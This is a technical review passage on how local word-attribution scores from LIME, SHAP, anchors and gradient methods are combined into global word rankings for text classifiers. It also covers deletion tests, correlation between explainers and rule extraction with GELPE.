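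| Per-occurrence average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lvert a_j \rvert$ | lets rare words reach the top |
| LIME's square-root score | $I = \sqrt{\sum_j \lvert a_j \rvert}$ | same as the absolute sum |
| NormLIME | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\lvert a_j \rvert}{T_j}\lvert a_j \rvert$ | favours words that dominate their texts |
| Entropy-weighted score | $\left(1 - \frac{H - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I$ | penalises words with influence in many classes |

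Suppose "the" has a score of 0.01 in each of 400 reviews and "dreadful" has a score of 0.5 in each of four. The sums of their absolute scores are 4 and 2, so "the" ranks higher. Averaging instead gives 0.01 and 0.5, so "dreadful" ranks first.

The square root in LIME's score doesn't affect the ranking. It is there because LIME uses the score to pick a small set of explanations to show a user. LIME adds up the global scores of the words that the set covers, and the root keeps a few very common words from dominating the total.

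Later papers give different versions of LIME's formula. Van der Linden and colleagues give the one in the table. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, give the square root of the sum of squares, and Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, add up the scores. These versions can produce different rankings. A word with four scores of 0.5 ranks above a word with one score of 1.5 by the absolute sum (2 against 1.5) but below it by the root of squares (1 against 1.5).

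Chen and Ji's top three words for BERT on IMDb film reviews were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling". They took irrelevant words in such lists as a sign that the classifier's predictions are unreliable. The list alone doesn't show this, because LIME's sampling noise or the summing of scores across texts could also have put "butcher" there.

Van der Linden and colleagues note that the square-root score assumes a word has a larger effect if its scores are higher and if it occurs more often. The second assumption is doubtful for text because words like "the" and "and" can reach a high total from many tiny scores. Their per-occurrence average avoids this problem but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. It also counts only nonzero scores as occurrences, so if LIME leaves a word without a score in most texts, those texts don't lower its average.

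The assumption about higher scores is also doubtful across texts, since scores depend on the number of words in the explanation and on the predicted probability. NormLIME, from Ahern and colleagues, adjusts for this by multiplying each score by its share of the text's total. A score of 0.3 contributes 0.15 when the total is 0.6 but only 0.03 when it is 3. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, not on text, and people preferred its class-level explanations to three alternatives.

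The entropy-weighted score uses the spread of a word's influence over the classes. Van der Linden and colleagues compute the square-root score $I_c$ separately for the texts of each class $c$ and turn the results into shares:

$$p_c = \frac{I_c}{\sum_{c'} I_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all of the influence falls in one class and highest when every class has an equal share. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies across all words. If there are two classes and the words' entropies span the full possible range, a word with nine-tenths of its absolute sum in one class gets a weight of only 0.19. Without the square root, which turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, the weight would be 0.53.

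*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) uses another hybrid. It takes the square root of a word's importance within one patient's notes to dampen extreme values, then multiplies the result by an inverse-document-frequency factor, which depends on how many documents contain the word.

### Anchors and the probabilistic score

Mor and colleagues aggregate anchors instead of graded scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced anchors as high-precision rules that state a locally sufficient condition for a prediction. In the single-word version, the word $w$ at position $i$ of document $d$ is an anchor if

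$$\Pr_{x \sim \Delta_d}\bigl[f(x) = f(d) \mid (w,i) \in x\bigr] \ge \tau$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted class, $\Delta_d$ is a distribution of altered versions of $d$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. To alter a document, the software masks some of its words and fills the gaps with a language model. The word is an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same when the word stays in place.

Suppose the earlier classifier, $0.3c + 0.7\,(a \text{ OR } b)$ for "superb", "brilliant" and "short", calls a review positive when its output exceeds 0.5, and each word other than the one under test is removed with probability ½. Keeping either "superb" or "brilliant" guarantees an output of at least 0.7, so the probability in the definition is 1. Keeping "short" preserves the prediction only if "superb" or "brilliant" remains, which has probability 0.75. With $\tau = 0.95$, "superb" and "brilliant"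 are anchors and "short" isn't, although leave-one-out gives a nonzero score only to "short".

Under this definition, even an irrelevant word such as "the" can become an anchor. If the classifier keeps its prediction for almost all altered versions of a document, the probability exceeds the threshold whichever word stays fixed.

Let $A^+$ be the number of times a word is an anchor in documents of one predicted class, and $A^-$ the number of times it occurs there without being one. The square-root score becomes $\sqrt{A^+}$ and the average becomes $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$. Mor and colleagues propose a third score, based on a simple model of noise. They assume that an anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$, in which case the word comes from an unknown distribution $q$. Otherwise the anchor is an error, and the word comes from the same distribution $p$ as the non-anchors. The expected share of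 a word among all anchors is then $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p$. Estimating $p$ from the non-anchors and solving for $q$ gives

$$\tilde q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

The result can be negative, so they apply a smoothing step that leaves the order unchanged.

The following invented counts show how much the three scores can differ. Suppose that the documents of one class contain 1,000 anchor occurrences and 100,000 non-anchor occurrences in all, and that $\alpha = 0.5$:

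| Word | Anchor | Non-anchor | Square root | Average | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 6,000 | **5.48** | 0.005 | 0 |
| broke | 25 | 75 | 5.00 | 0.25 | **0.049** |
| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.002 |

The square-root score ranks "the" first because it has the most anchors. The average ranks "mouths" first because of a single occurrence. The probabilistic score ranks "broke" first. If half of the 1,000 anchors are errors and "the" makes up 6% of the non-anchors, about 30 errors should fall on "the", which matches the number observed. For "broke", the expected number of errors is less than one.

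The ranking depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the score is a word's share of the anchors, and "the" comes first again. In this example "broke" overtakes it once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.92. "Mouths" can't come first at any value of $\alpha$, because a word with one anchor in 1,000 scores at most $0.001/\alpha$.

The real lists from Mor and colleagues show similar patterns. For toy reviews that the classifier labelled as not spam, the square-root list included "it", "the" and "to", while the average list included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The probabilistic list contained "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "it" and "would", so the probabilistic method only partly corrects for noise.

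### Deleting the top words across a corpus

Van der Linden and colleagues tested global rankings by adapting a deletion test for single explanations. From each text $x$, they removed words in the order of the global ranking and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. If $x^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, the score is

$$\text{AOPC}_K = \frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(k)})\bigr]\Bigr\rangle$$

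The angle brackets mean an average over all texts, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A good ranking should produce a high curve that rises steeply from the first deletions.

The experiments used LIME to explain two classifiers. An LSTM classified sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. A convolutional network classified posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts on 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy. For both classifiers, LIME's square-root score did only slightly better than deleting random words, and its curve started no more steeply than the one for random deletion. The average and the entropy-weighted score did much better. The average was slightly ahead of the entropy-weighted score on the sentiment sentences, while the entropy-weighted score led by more on the newsgroups.

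They suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. A word that is decisive for one newsgroup topic may score low in posts on the other 19, which lowers its average. Averaging within each class would remove much of the problem, but they used class-specific scores only to plot the top words of each topic. In those plots, common words and punctuation marks appeared among the top words under the square-root score but not under the other two.

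Mor and colleagues changed the test. They removed only the 20 top words of a class, so a document that contains none of them stays as it is. They used four datasets, with documents of at most 200 characters:

- tweets about the coronavirus, classified by sentiment
- tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma*, also classified by sentiment
- Amazon reviews of toys and games, classified as spam or not
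- Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, classified in the same way

The main results are for DeBERTa, an encoder model related to BERT. Results for BERT and logistic regression were similar. The probabilistic score consistently had the steepest initial curve. The square-root and entropy-weighted scores performed similarly to it overall, and the average performed worst. Entropy weighting changed little because most words were anchors in at most one class.

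The average did well in the 2019 experiments and badly in these, while the square-root score did the reverse. Differences between the tests explain at least part of this. In the test by van der Linden and colleagues, every text loses $k$ words, so a rare word has its full effect wherever it occurs. In the later test, a word that occurs in one document out of thousands can hardly move the mean, even if it decides how that document is classified. The explanations also differ. LIME can give "the" a small score in every text, but most occurrences of "the" never pass the anchor threshold.

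Both teams also tested their word rankings on the documents they had used to produce them. New documents would be a harder test, especially for the average, which can rank a word first because of a single occurrence.

### Faster anchors and a test with inserted sentences

Finding anchors for a whole corpus is slow because each word requires many altered documents. The public software took Mor and colleagues almost two days for 10,000 documents, and over an hour after they had optimised the code. They reduced the time further in several ways:

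- They gave the language model 50 instead of 500 candidate words for each gap, which often improved the results.
- They accepted less statistical certainty about whether each word is an anchor, since errors partly average out over a corpus.
- They lowered the threshold $\tau$ for words that had often been anchors before. This shortcut reduced quality the most.
- They skipped stop words, words with fewer than five occurrences, and words that could no longer reach the top 20 even if all of their remaining occurrences were anchors.

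The shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster. Using all of them together usually lowered the deletion score somewhat, and the resulting word lists generally shared about 80% of their words with those from the full computation. The program also keeps a provisional list as it runs, so a user can stop it early.

To check that the top words influence the classifier, Mor and colleagues wrote eight short sentences, each built around a top-ten word. They appended each sentence to every document of the opposite class and measured how much accuracy fell. Then they repeated the test with the word replaced or left out. Appending "People shouldn't fret over this crisis" lowered accuracy by 62 points, but by only 2 when "situation" replaced "crisis". Across the eight sentences, accuracy fell by 32 to 62 points with the top word and by 0 to 8 without it.

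This is strong evidence that the classifier is sensitive to these words, but much weaker evidence for the probabilistic score, because Mor and colleagues didn't try words from the competing lists. On the coronavirus tweets, the probabilistic and square-root scores put the same eight words first, in a slightly different order. Some replacements also change the meaning, as when "That game's theme is love" becomes a sentence about animals.

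Ebert and colleagues compared their list with others. Using a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, they scored each token by the size of its gradient. For each comment, they kept the five highest scores, set the rest to zero and scaled the resulting vector to a fixed length. They then averaged the scores over all toxic comments in the training set and took the ten highest-ranking tokens with at least 20 occurrences. The average includes comments without the token, so it ranks tokens the same way a sum would. The limit of five per comment keeps out common words with small scores, though special tokens often took one or two of the five places.

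They inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments, and in a second test masked it in toxic ones:

| Word list | Rise in toxicity probability when inserted | Fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ten top words by aggregated scores | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Ten words most associated with the toxic label in the training data | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Published list of 13 identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

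The aggregated scores therefore identified influential words better than word counts did. The comparison with identity terms is less informative because that list was not meant to contain the words with the greatest effect.

### Context, negation and cancelling effects

A word's global score can differ from its local score in every text. In the three-word classifier, the Shapley value of "superb" is 0.35 when "brilliant" is also present and 0.7 when it isn't. If half of the reviews with "superb" also contain "brilliant", the average is 0.525, which is not its value in any review. The average would change with the mix of reviews even if the classifier stayed the same.

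Negation is harder still. The documentation for Alibi, an explanation library, describes sentiment examples in which LIME scores "not" as positive in one sentence and negative in another. Multi-word anchors can handle this by pairing "not" with "good" for a negative prediction and with "bad" for a positive one. The single-word anchors that Mor and colleagues count can't express such pairs. "Not" came first in their probabilistic list for non-spam toy reviews, but the list doesn't show what it negated.

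Suppose "not" has a score of −0.4 for the positive class in "not good" and +0.4 in "not bad". The signed average is 0, as if the word had no influence. The average of the absolute values is 0.4, which reflects the strength of the word's influence but not its direction. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two measures for channels of sensor data. It takes the absolute value of the average to play down features with mixed signs, and the average of absolute values to find the most active ones. Reporting both measures for words would reveal cancellation, since a large gap between them means the signs were mixed.

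Splitting by predicted class doesn't solve the problem. "Not" supports the negative prediction in "not good" and the positive one in "not bad", so it gets a high score for both classes. The entropy-weighted score then ranks it low, as if it were uninformative.

Okeson and colleagues point out that averages also hide outliers and small groups. They suggest also ranking features by other statistics, such as the range between the highest and lowest score, which picks out features with a strong effect on at least a few cases. Seven developers tried four such rankings on models of tabular data. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, because they saw more of its complications, and they worried about how long the comparison would take.

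Another remedy is to group similar explanations before summarising them. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) constructed data in which only feature A predicts the class for half of the cases and only feature B does for the other half. A single average would make the two features look about equally important in every case. Their method clusters explanations by how similarly they rank features, and it found two groups, each with about half of the cases. A had 93% of the importance in one group, and B had 95% in the other.

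Ebert and colleagues clustered explanations of 2,500 IMDb reviews that BERT classified as negative. One cluster had top tokens such as "10", "4", "3" and "/", because its reviews contained ratings such as "4 / 10", which reveal the label. The cluster contained half of the reviews with such ratings and almost no other reviews. Clustering by the tokens' association with the label failed to find this group, because "3" alone occurs in both positive and negative reviews. But their method ignores word order and position, so it can show that "4" and "10" matter together but not that "4 / 10" differs from "10 / 4".

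Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, grouped words by what the speaker is doing. Their classifier predicts whether a person or a language model wrote the customer's side of a conversation about hotels or travel. They matched parts of each message to dialogue acts, such as stating the number of travellers, and built a separate list of top words for each act and class. To reuse the probabilistic score of Mor and colleagues, they counted a token with a positive attribution as an anchor for "AI" and one with a negative attribution as an anchor for "human". They also tried a log-odds score that compares word frequencies in the two groups.

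Deleting the top words for each dialogue act lowered the predicted probability more than deleting the top words of a single global list. The difference was statistically significant for both datasets, both classes and both scores. The dialogue-act lists were also more specific. For example, when stating travel needs, language models tended to add questions such as "any recommendations?", while people mentioned "my wife" or friends. The larger drop in probability may be partly because words typical of a dialogue act are more likely to occur in a message that performs it, and deleting a word that isn't there has no effect.

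## Experiments comparing methods by their global scores

Global word scores let researchers compare two explanation methods over a whole corpus with one correlation, instead of averaging the similarity of thousands of separate explanations. *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) did this for classifiers of moral values in tweets. In 2024, Agiollo and colleagues added spam and question classifiers and used the global scores to extract if-then rules. In both papers, the scores from most pairs of methods hardly correlated.

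They had expected the scores of reliable methods to converge when combined over many texts, though they accept that methods may differ on a single text. They argue that a classifier relies on the same set of concepts for all its predictions, so if two methods' combined scores don't correlate, at least one of the methods is unreliable.

### Seven methods and nine datasets

In the 2024 experiments, Agiollo and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on each of nine datasets, using 70% of the texts for training and 30% for testing:

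- SMS messages and YouTube comments, each either spam or legitimate
- TREC questions in six classes, such as questions about people, locations or numbers
- six collections of tweets, about All Lives Matter (ALM), Black Lives Matter (BLM), the Baltimore protests (BLT), the 2016 US presidential election (ELE), the MeToo movement (MT) and Hurricane Sandy (SND)

Each tweet has one or more of 11 labels. Ten are moral values in opposing pairs, such as care and harm, and the eleventh is "non-moral". BERT's macro F1, a classification score averaged over the classes, was above 95% on the spam and question datasets but only 52–83% on the tweets. The 2023 experiments covered the same six collections of tweets, a seventh with hate speech and offensive language, and all seven combined.

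Both papers compare plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP, LAT, SHAP and LIME. The procedure has five steps:

1. Explain the test texts with each method.
2. Group the scores by lemma.
3. Combine each lemma's scores into one global score per class, using a sum, an average, or either of these on absolute values.
4. Rescale each method's global scores for a class so that they run from 0 to 1.
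5. For each pair of methods, calculate Pearson's correlation over all lemmas separately for each class, and average the results over the $M$ classes:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r\bigl(J_m, J'_m\bigr)$$

Here $J_m$ and $J'_m$ are the two methods' global scores for class $m$. Spearman's correlation and a simple distance between the lists gave similar results.

The average over classes gives every class the same weight, so for the tweets, a label that BERT rarely predicts counts as much as a common one. If BERT's probability for a rare label hardly changes, all of the scores for that label are tiny, and their correlation may mostly reflect error.

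### Which methods correlated

When the global scores were averages, plain gradients, gradient × input and LRP had moderate to high correlations with each other. Agiollo and colleagues attribute this to all three using gradients. But integrated gradients, which also uses gradients, showed little or no correlation with gradient × input. LIME and SHAP showed no correlation with each other, although both work by altering the text. Most other pairs also had very low correlations.

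The agreement among the three clustered methods is weak evidence that they are right, because LRP is closely related to gradient × input, and related calculations can share errors.

The methods disagreed no less often on the easy datasets. BERT's F1 on the SMS messages was 98.7%, but in the message where the methods agreed least, SHAP gave its highest score to "anti", plain gradients to "invest" and LRP to "in". Even in the message where they agreed most, LIME and SHAP gave every token a score near zero, while the other methods did not.

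The result for LIME and SHAP is hard to reconcile with some comparisons on single texts. Kamp and colleagues found that these two methods agreed more than any other pair when explaining DistilBERT's predictions on sentence pairs. Averaging over texts shouldn't destroy agreement on individual texts, so the difference between the two experiments may come from the datasets, the settings of LIME and SHAP, or how the correlation treats rare words.

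### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging over texts removes differences between methods that vary at random from one text to the next, but not systematic differences. In the three-word classifier, adding "brilliant" to a text lowers the score of "superb" from 0.7 to 0 with leave-one-out, but only to 0.35 with Shapley values. Both methods always give "short" a score of 0.3.

Suppose 80% of the reviews with "superb" also contain "brilliant". The average score of "superb" is then 0.14 for leave-one-out and 0.42 for Shapley values. Leave-one-out ranks "short" first and Shapley values rank "superb" first, even with a million reviews. Both sets of scores are exact, so a conflict between global scores doesn't prove that one method is unreliable.

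As with single texts, it is fair to expect methods to agree only if they estimate the same quantity. Agiollo and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be low because some of the methods are unreliable, or because each method picks out a different part of the model's reasoning. If the second reason is right, the methods could all be correct.

Their conclusion is also limited because they used only BERT. They expect even lower correlations on larger language models but did not measure this. A BiLSTM trained on the same tweets would have been a useful comparison, because Neely and colleagues found much higher agreement on single texts for a BiLSTM than for DistilBERT.

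### Why sums correlate so strongly

Agiollo and colleagues compared the four ways of combining scores on ALM. Methods that hardly correlated when scores were averaged correlated strongly when scores were summed. The researchers don't regard this as real agreement, because common words get the highest sums whichever method produced the scores.

A small invented example shows how large this effect can be:

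| Lemma | Texts | Average, method A | Average, method B | Sum, method A | Sum, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| film | 500 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 5 | 15 |
| dull | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 |
| superb | 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 | 10 |

The correlation between the two methods is 0.00 for the averages and 0.95 for the sums, and the word "the" accounts for almost all of the correlation between the sums.

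More generally, a lemma's sum is its average multiplied by the number of times it occurs. Let $c$ be the coefficient of variation of these counts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, and let $s$ be the same quantity for each method's averages. If the two methods' averages are unrelated to each other and to the counts, and both have positive means, the expected correlation between the sums is

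$$r = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2 + c^2s^2}$$

Word counts vary widely, so $c$ is large. With $c = 5$, two unrelated methods would have a correlation of 0.49 if $s = 1$ and 0.79 if $s = 0.5$. If positive and negative averages balance out, this correlation disappears, because frequent words can then have large sums of either sign.

This helps to explain why correlations were higher when Agiollo and colleagues used absolute values, which can't cancel out when summed. Absolute values also hide cases where two methods give a word opposite signs. Even the signed sums correlated strongly, which fits their observation that most methods give many more large positive scores than large negative ones.

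The formulas in both papers don't match these results. They define the average as the sum divided by $N$, the upper limit of the sum over texts. Since this divides every lemma's score by the same number, sums and averages would produce identical correlations. The reported gap implies that the software divided by something that differs between lemmas, most likely the number of times the lemma occurs or the number of texts containing it. That would also match the average's stated purpose of stopping frequent lemmas from dominating.

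*TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models by topic, multiplies the sum of a word's absolute Shapley values by a weight, which is either 1 or the inverse of the word's number of occurrences. The weight determines whether the word's score is a total or an average.

The rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 is harmless but unnecessary, because it doesn't change Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. It affects only the distance between lists.

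A baseline of shuffled scores, like the one Kamp and colleagues used for single texts, would show how much of a correlation comes from word frequency.

### Rare lemmas and noisy averages

Averages avoid the frequency problem, but a lemma that occurs once then has the same weight in the correlation as one that occurs 500 times, although its score is much less certain. Many of the averages are based on one or two scores, because about half of the distinct words in a typical corpus occur only once and the test set for ALM contains only some 1,300 tweets.

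Random error lowers correlations by a known amount. Define the reliability $\rho$ of a method's global scores as the share of their variance that reflects real differences between lemmas. If the errors of two methods are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

If both methods have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.3. Reliability rises with the number of texts, so if scores from one text have a reliability of 0.3, averages over 10 texts have 0.81 and averages over 100 have 0.98. Restricting the comparison to lemmas that occur at least ten times would remove much of the problem.

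How far this explains the reported correlations depends on which differences count as error. Both methods explain the same tweets, so if a rare lemma occurs in an unusual context, the context affects both of its scores and need not lower the correlation. LIME's random sampling does lower it, because SHAP doesn't share its random errors. Differences in how the two methods respond to a particular context also lower it, and would cancel out only over many texts. Rare lemmas don't force every correlation toward zero, since the gradient methods still cluster together.

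Noise affects LIME and SHAP more when the classifier is very confident. If BERT assigns a probability near 1 and no single word changes it much, the true scores are close to zero and sampling error can determine how the words are ranked. The SMS message in which both methods gave every token almost no influence looks like such a case. Explaining the logit instead of the probability would test this.

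However, noise can fully explain a low correlation only if the reliabilities are also very low. If the reliabilities were 0.3 and the observed correlation 0.05, the corrected correlation would still be only 0.17. For it to reach 1, the reliabilities would have to be about 0.05. Researchers can estimate a method's reliability by splitting the texts at random into two halves and correlating the method's global scores between them. Without this check, they can't tell whether the low correlations reflect real differences between the methods' explanations, random error or both.

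Sums exaggerate agreement between the methods because word frequency is common to both, while unweighted averages understate it because they include so many poorly measured lemmas. Agiollo and colleagues call the average the least biased option. That is reasonable for ranking words, but a low correlation is weak evidence that the methods disagree unless each lemma occurs a minimum number of times.

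Retraining adds another source of variation. Agiollo and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so every method explained a model with the same quirks. That makes the comparison fair, but another training run might produce different clusters. Training the model repeatedly, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did for their keyword lists, would show whether it does.

The closest later evidence comes from speech. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) merged fine-grained scores within each recording into word scores, which should have smoothed out small variations and raised agreement. On the tasks where words matter, agreement still didn't exceed 0.6 under any combination of conditions. Methods that alter the input became much more reliable when the alterations covered whole words from the start. Merging scores within one recording is different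 from combining them over a corpus, but these results suggest that combining scores afterwards can't fully correct noisy measurements.

### Comparison with moral dictionaries

Agiollo and colleagues also compared the global scores with two dictionaries of words that people associate with moral values. Experts compiled the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) by hand from a large list of words. The extended version (eMFD) is based on passages that a large group of people marked in texts. On BLT, none of the seven methods correlated positively with either dictionary, no matter how the researchers combined the scores.

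They argue that the explanation methods must be misrepresenting BERT, because it learns human-like concepts in most language tasks and it is unreasonable to suppose that it ignored them here. This argument uses plausibility as a test of faithfulness. If BERT relied on the name of a politician or a street to recognise tweets about betrayal, a faithful explanation would give that name a high score even though the dictionary would not.

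BERT may not have learned the concepts in the dictionaries. Its macro F1 on BLT was only 64.5%, and the tweets all concern one series of protests, so words specific to the event may predict the labels well. *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023) uses the same collections of tweets to study how the expression of moral values varies between domains.

The correlation is also an insensitive measure, because a dictionary covers only a small part of a corpus's vocabulary and gives the other lemmas no score. Suppose it lists 2% of the lemmas, and a method scores these one standard deviation higher on average than the rest. Despite this clear difference, the correlation would be only about 0.14. Noise in the scores of rare lemmas would reduce it further.

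A better comparison would also correlate the dictionaries with how strongly each lemma is associated with the moral labels in the training tweets. If there were no correlation, the dictionaries would describe this dataset poorly, and the result would be little evidence about the explanation methods. A correlation would make the failure of all seven methods more surprising, though BERT could still be relying on other words.

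### Extracting rules with GELPE

Correlations don't show which method is better, so the 2024 paper adds a different comparison. GELPE (Global Explanations from Local Post-hoc Explainers) takes the top words from one explanation method and builds a surrogate model from them, a list of rules that imitates BERT. If one method's words allow a better imitation than another's, Agiollo and colleagues regard that method as more reliable. The procedure is as follows:

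1. For each class, select the $K$ lemmas with the highest average scores.
2. Add skipgrams, which here are ordered pairs of selected lemmas that occur within a span of five tokens in the training texts.
3. Represent each text by a list of ones and zeros that records which lemmas and skipgrams it contains.
4. Train a decision tree with CART, a standard algorithm, to predict BERT's output for each text instead of the human label. At each step, CART chooses the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes.
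5. Turn each end point of the tree into a rule. The rules apply in order, and each one is used only if no earlier rule has matched.

If the selected lemmas include "moving", "great" and "dull", the review "Superb, moving film with great music" gets a 1 for the first two and a 0 for "dull". It also gets a 1 for the skipgram "moving + great", because the words appear in that order and close enough together. The tree can split on any of these features, but not on other words or on grammar.

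To keep the number of rules manageable, the depth of the tree (the largest number of questions before a decision) has a limit:

$$\text{depth} = 5 \cdot \frac{\Lambda}{K\,|Y|}$$

$\Lambda$ is the total number of selected lemmas and skipgrams, and $|Y|$ is the number of classes. If the classes share no lemmas and there are no skipgrams, the limit is 5 and the tree can have at most 32 rules. If there are three skipgrams for every lemma, the limit is 20. A method whose top words often occur near each other therefore gets a larger tree.

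Some of the rules are easy to understand. With LIME and $K = 50$, the program for YouTube comments has 32 rules. It recognises spam by the lemma "org", which comes from links, by "subscribe" and "sub", and by misspellings such as "suscribe". The last rule labels all remaining comments as spam. A SHAP-based program for BLM labels tweets with "murder" as "harm" and those with "justice", or with "standing" followed by "injustice", as "fairness".

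### Fidelity and the majority class

Fidelity is the share of texts for which the rules give BERT's prediction. The table lists it in per cent for five datasets, with $K = 50$ before the slash and $K = 250$ after it:

| Method | SMS | YouTube | BLT | ELE | SND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 87.0 / 91.6 | 69.2 / 76.8 | 92.6 / 92.8 | 68.5 / 76.2 | 45.4 / 61.7 |
| Plain gradients | 87.4 / 91.6 | 69.2 / 76.4 | 93.6 / 92.8 | 69.0 / 76.8 | 46.5 / 62.6 |
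| LAT | 87.4 / 91.0 | 66.0 / 84.4 | 90.2 / 92.5 | 58.9 / 69.1 | 38.6 / 57.3 |
| LRP | 86.6 / 90.8 | 65.2 / 70.0 | 92.3 / 92.9 | 72.8 / 75.8 | 40.0 / 61.0 |
| SHAP | 86.4 / 86.4 | 43.2 / 80.4 | 95.7 / 94.1 | 67.6 / 70.5 | 57.0 / 57.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.2 / 86.4 | 82.4 / 87.2 | 93.7 / 93.6 | 68.3 / 74.1 | 60.5 / 58.6 |
| LIME | 86.2 / 86.8 | 88.0 / 92.8 | 95.3 / 95.1 | 73.6 / 76.7 | 61.2 / 60.1 |

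Agiollo and colleagues describe the fidelity on the two spam datasets as high, which is misleading for the SMS messages. According to the collection's readme, *SMS Spam Collection v.1*, by Almeida and Gómez Hidalgo, 4,827 of the collection's 5,574 messages (86.6%) are legitimate. BERT classifies these messages almost perfectly, so a single rule that labels every message as legitimate would also have a fidelity of about 87%.

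With $K = 50$, every method is within one percentage point of that figure. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME don't exceed 86.8% at any value of $K$, so the words they selected added almost nothing. The best result, 91.8% for gradient × input with $K = 200$, closes about two-fifths of the gap between the constant guess and perfect imitation. All of the SMS values are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test on 500 messages. If so, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and most differences between methods at small $K$ are too small to interpret.

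The YouTube results are more informative because the classes are balanced. About half of the 1,956 comments in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *YouTube Spam Collection* (2017) are spam. Agiollo and colleagues list 2,403 comments and don't explain the difference. LIME's fidelity of 88% to 94% is far above what a constant guess would score. SHAP's 43.2% with $K = 50$ is below that, but doubling $K$ raised it to 75.2%.

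The tweet results don't include how often BERT predicted its most common class. BLT probably resembles the SMS messages. Every method's fidelity on BLT is at least 90% and hardly changes with $K$, even though BERT's macro F1 is modest, as we would expect if BERT gave most of the tweets the same label. On ELE and SND, the lowest fidelity values are 59% and 39%. Unless the trees badly overfitted, always guessing BERT's most common class should score no higher than roughly these values, because a tree can always make that same guess. By that standard, the best rules did learn something about BERT, but they still fail to reproduce about a quarter of its predictions on ELE and more than a third on SND.

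It is also unclear what counts as a match on the tweets. BERT can assign several moral values to one tweet, while each rule in the published example leads to a single value, so fidelity would depend on how the software reduced BERT's labels to one or compared the two outputs. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would avoid the problem of the dominant class and make this choice visible.

### Which method supplies the best words

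LIME was the best method on YouTube at every value of $K$. On SMS it was among the worst, and the gradient methods and LAT did better. On BLT, SHAP was best with $K = 50$ and LIME was best with larger values. On ELE and SND, LIME was best with $K = 50$, but plain gradients were slightly ahead with $K = 250$, by 0.06 percentage points, or one tweet, on ELE.

This variation shrinks as $K$ grows. On SND, the gap between the best and worst methods fell from 22.5 points with $K = 50$ to 5.4 points with $K = 250$. With 250 lemmas for each class, the lists cover so much of the vocabulary that CART can find useful words in any of them. The smaller lists are a better test of the explanation methods, and LIME did best with them on three of the five datasets.

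The programs also differ greatly in size, which fidelity alone doesn't reveal. The paper gives the number of rules for YouTube and ELE:

| Method | YouTube, $K=50$ | YouTube, $K=250$ | ELE, $K=50$ | ELE, $K=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 30 | 66 | 430 | 296 |
| Plain gradients | 30 | 73 | 422 | 369 |
| LAT | 20 | 64 | 639 | 360 |
| LRP | 37 | 48 | 390 | 364 |
| SHAP | 14 | 33 | 16 | 16 |
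| Integrated gradients | 48 | 52 | 17 | 72 |
| LIME | 32 | 68 | 64 | 131 |

On ELE with $K = 50$, integrated gradients reached a fidelity of 68.3% with 17 rules, while gradient × input needed 430 rules to reach 68.5%. The gradient × input rules also had about 20 conditions each, compared with four for integrated gradients. With $K = 250$, LIME had almost the same fidelity as plain gradients with about a third as many rules. Several of the long programs did no better than much shorter ones, although Agiollo and colleagues conclude that ELE requires long programs for satisfactory fidelity.

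The depth limit probably causes part of the difference in size. Rules with 20 conditions require at least three skipgrams for every available lemma, so the top lemmas of the gradient methods must often occur close together. SHAP's short rules suggest that its top lemmas rarely occur close together, perhaps because averaging moved rare words to the top. A fair comparison would give every method a tree of the same maximum size.

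Large programs also lose the speed advantage that Agiollo and colleagues emphasise. On BLM, BERT took 0.028 seconds per tweet on an ordinary processor. The SHAP program with $K = 50$ took 0.011 seconds, but the LIME program with $K = 250$ took 0.235 seconds and used about four times as much energy as BERT.

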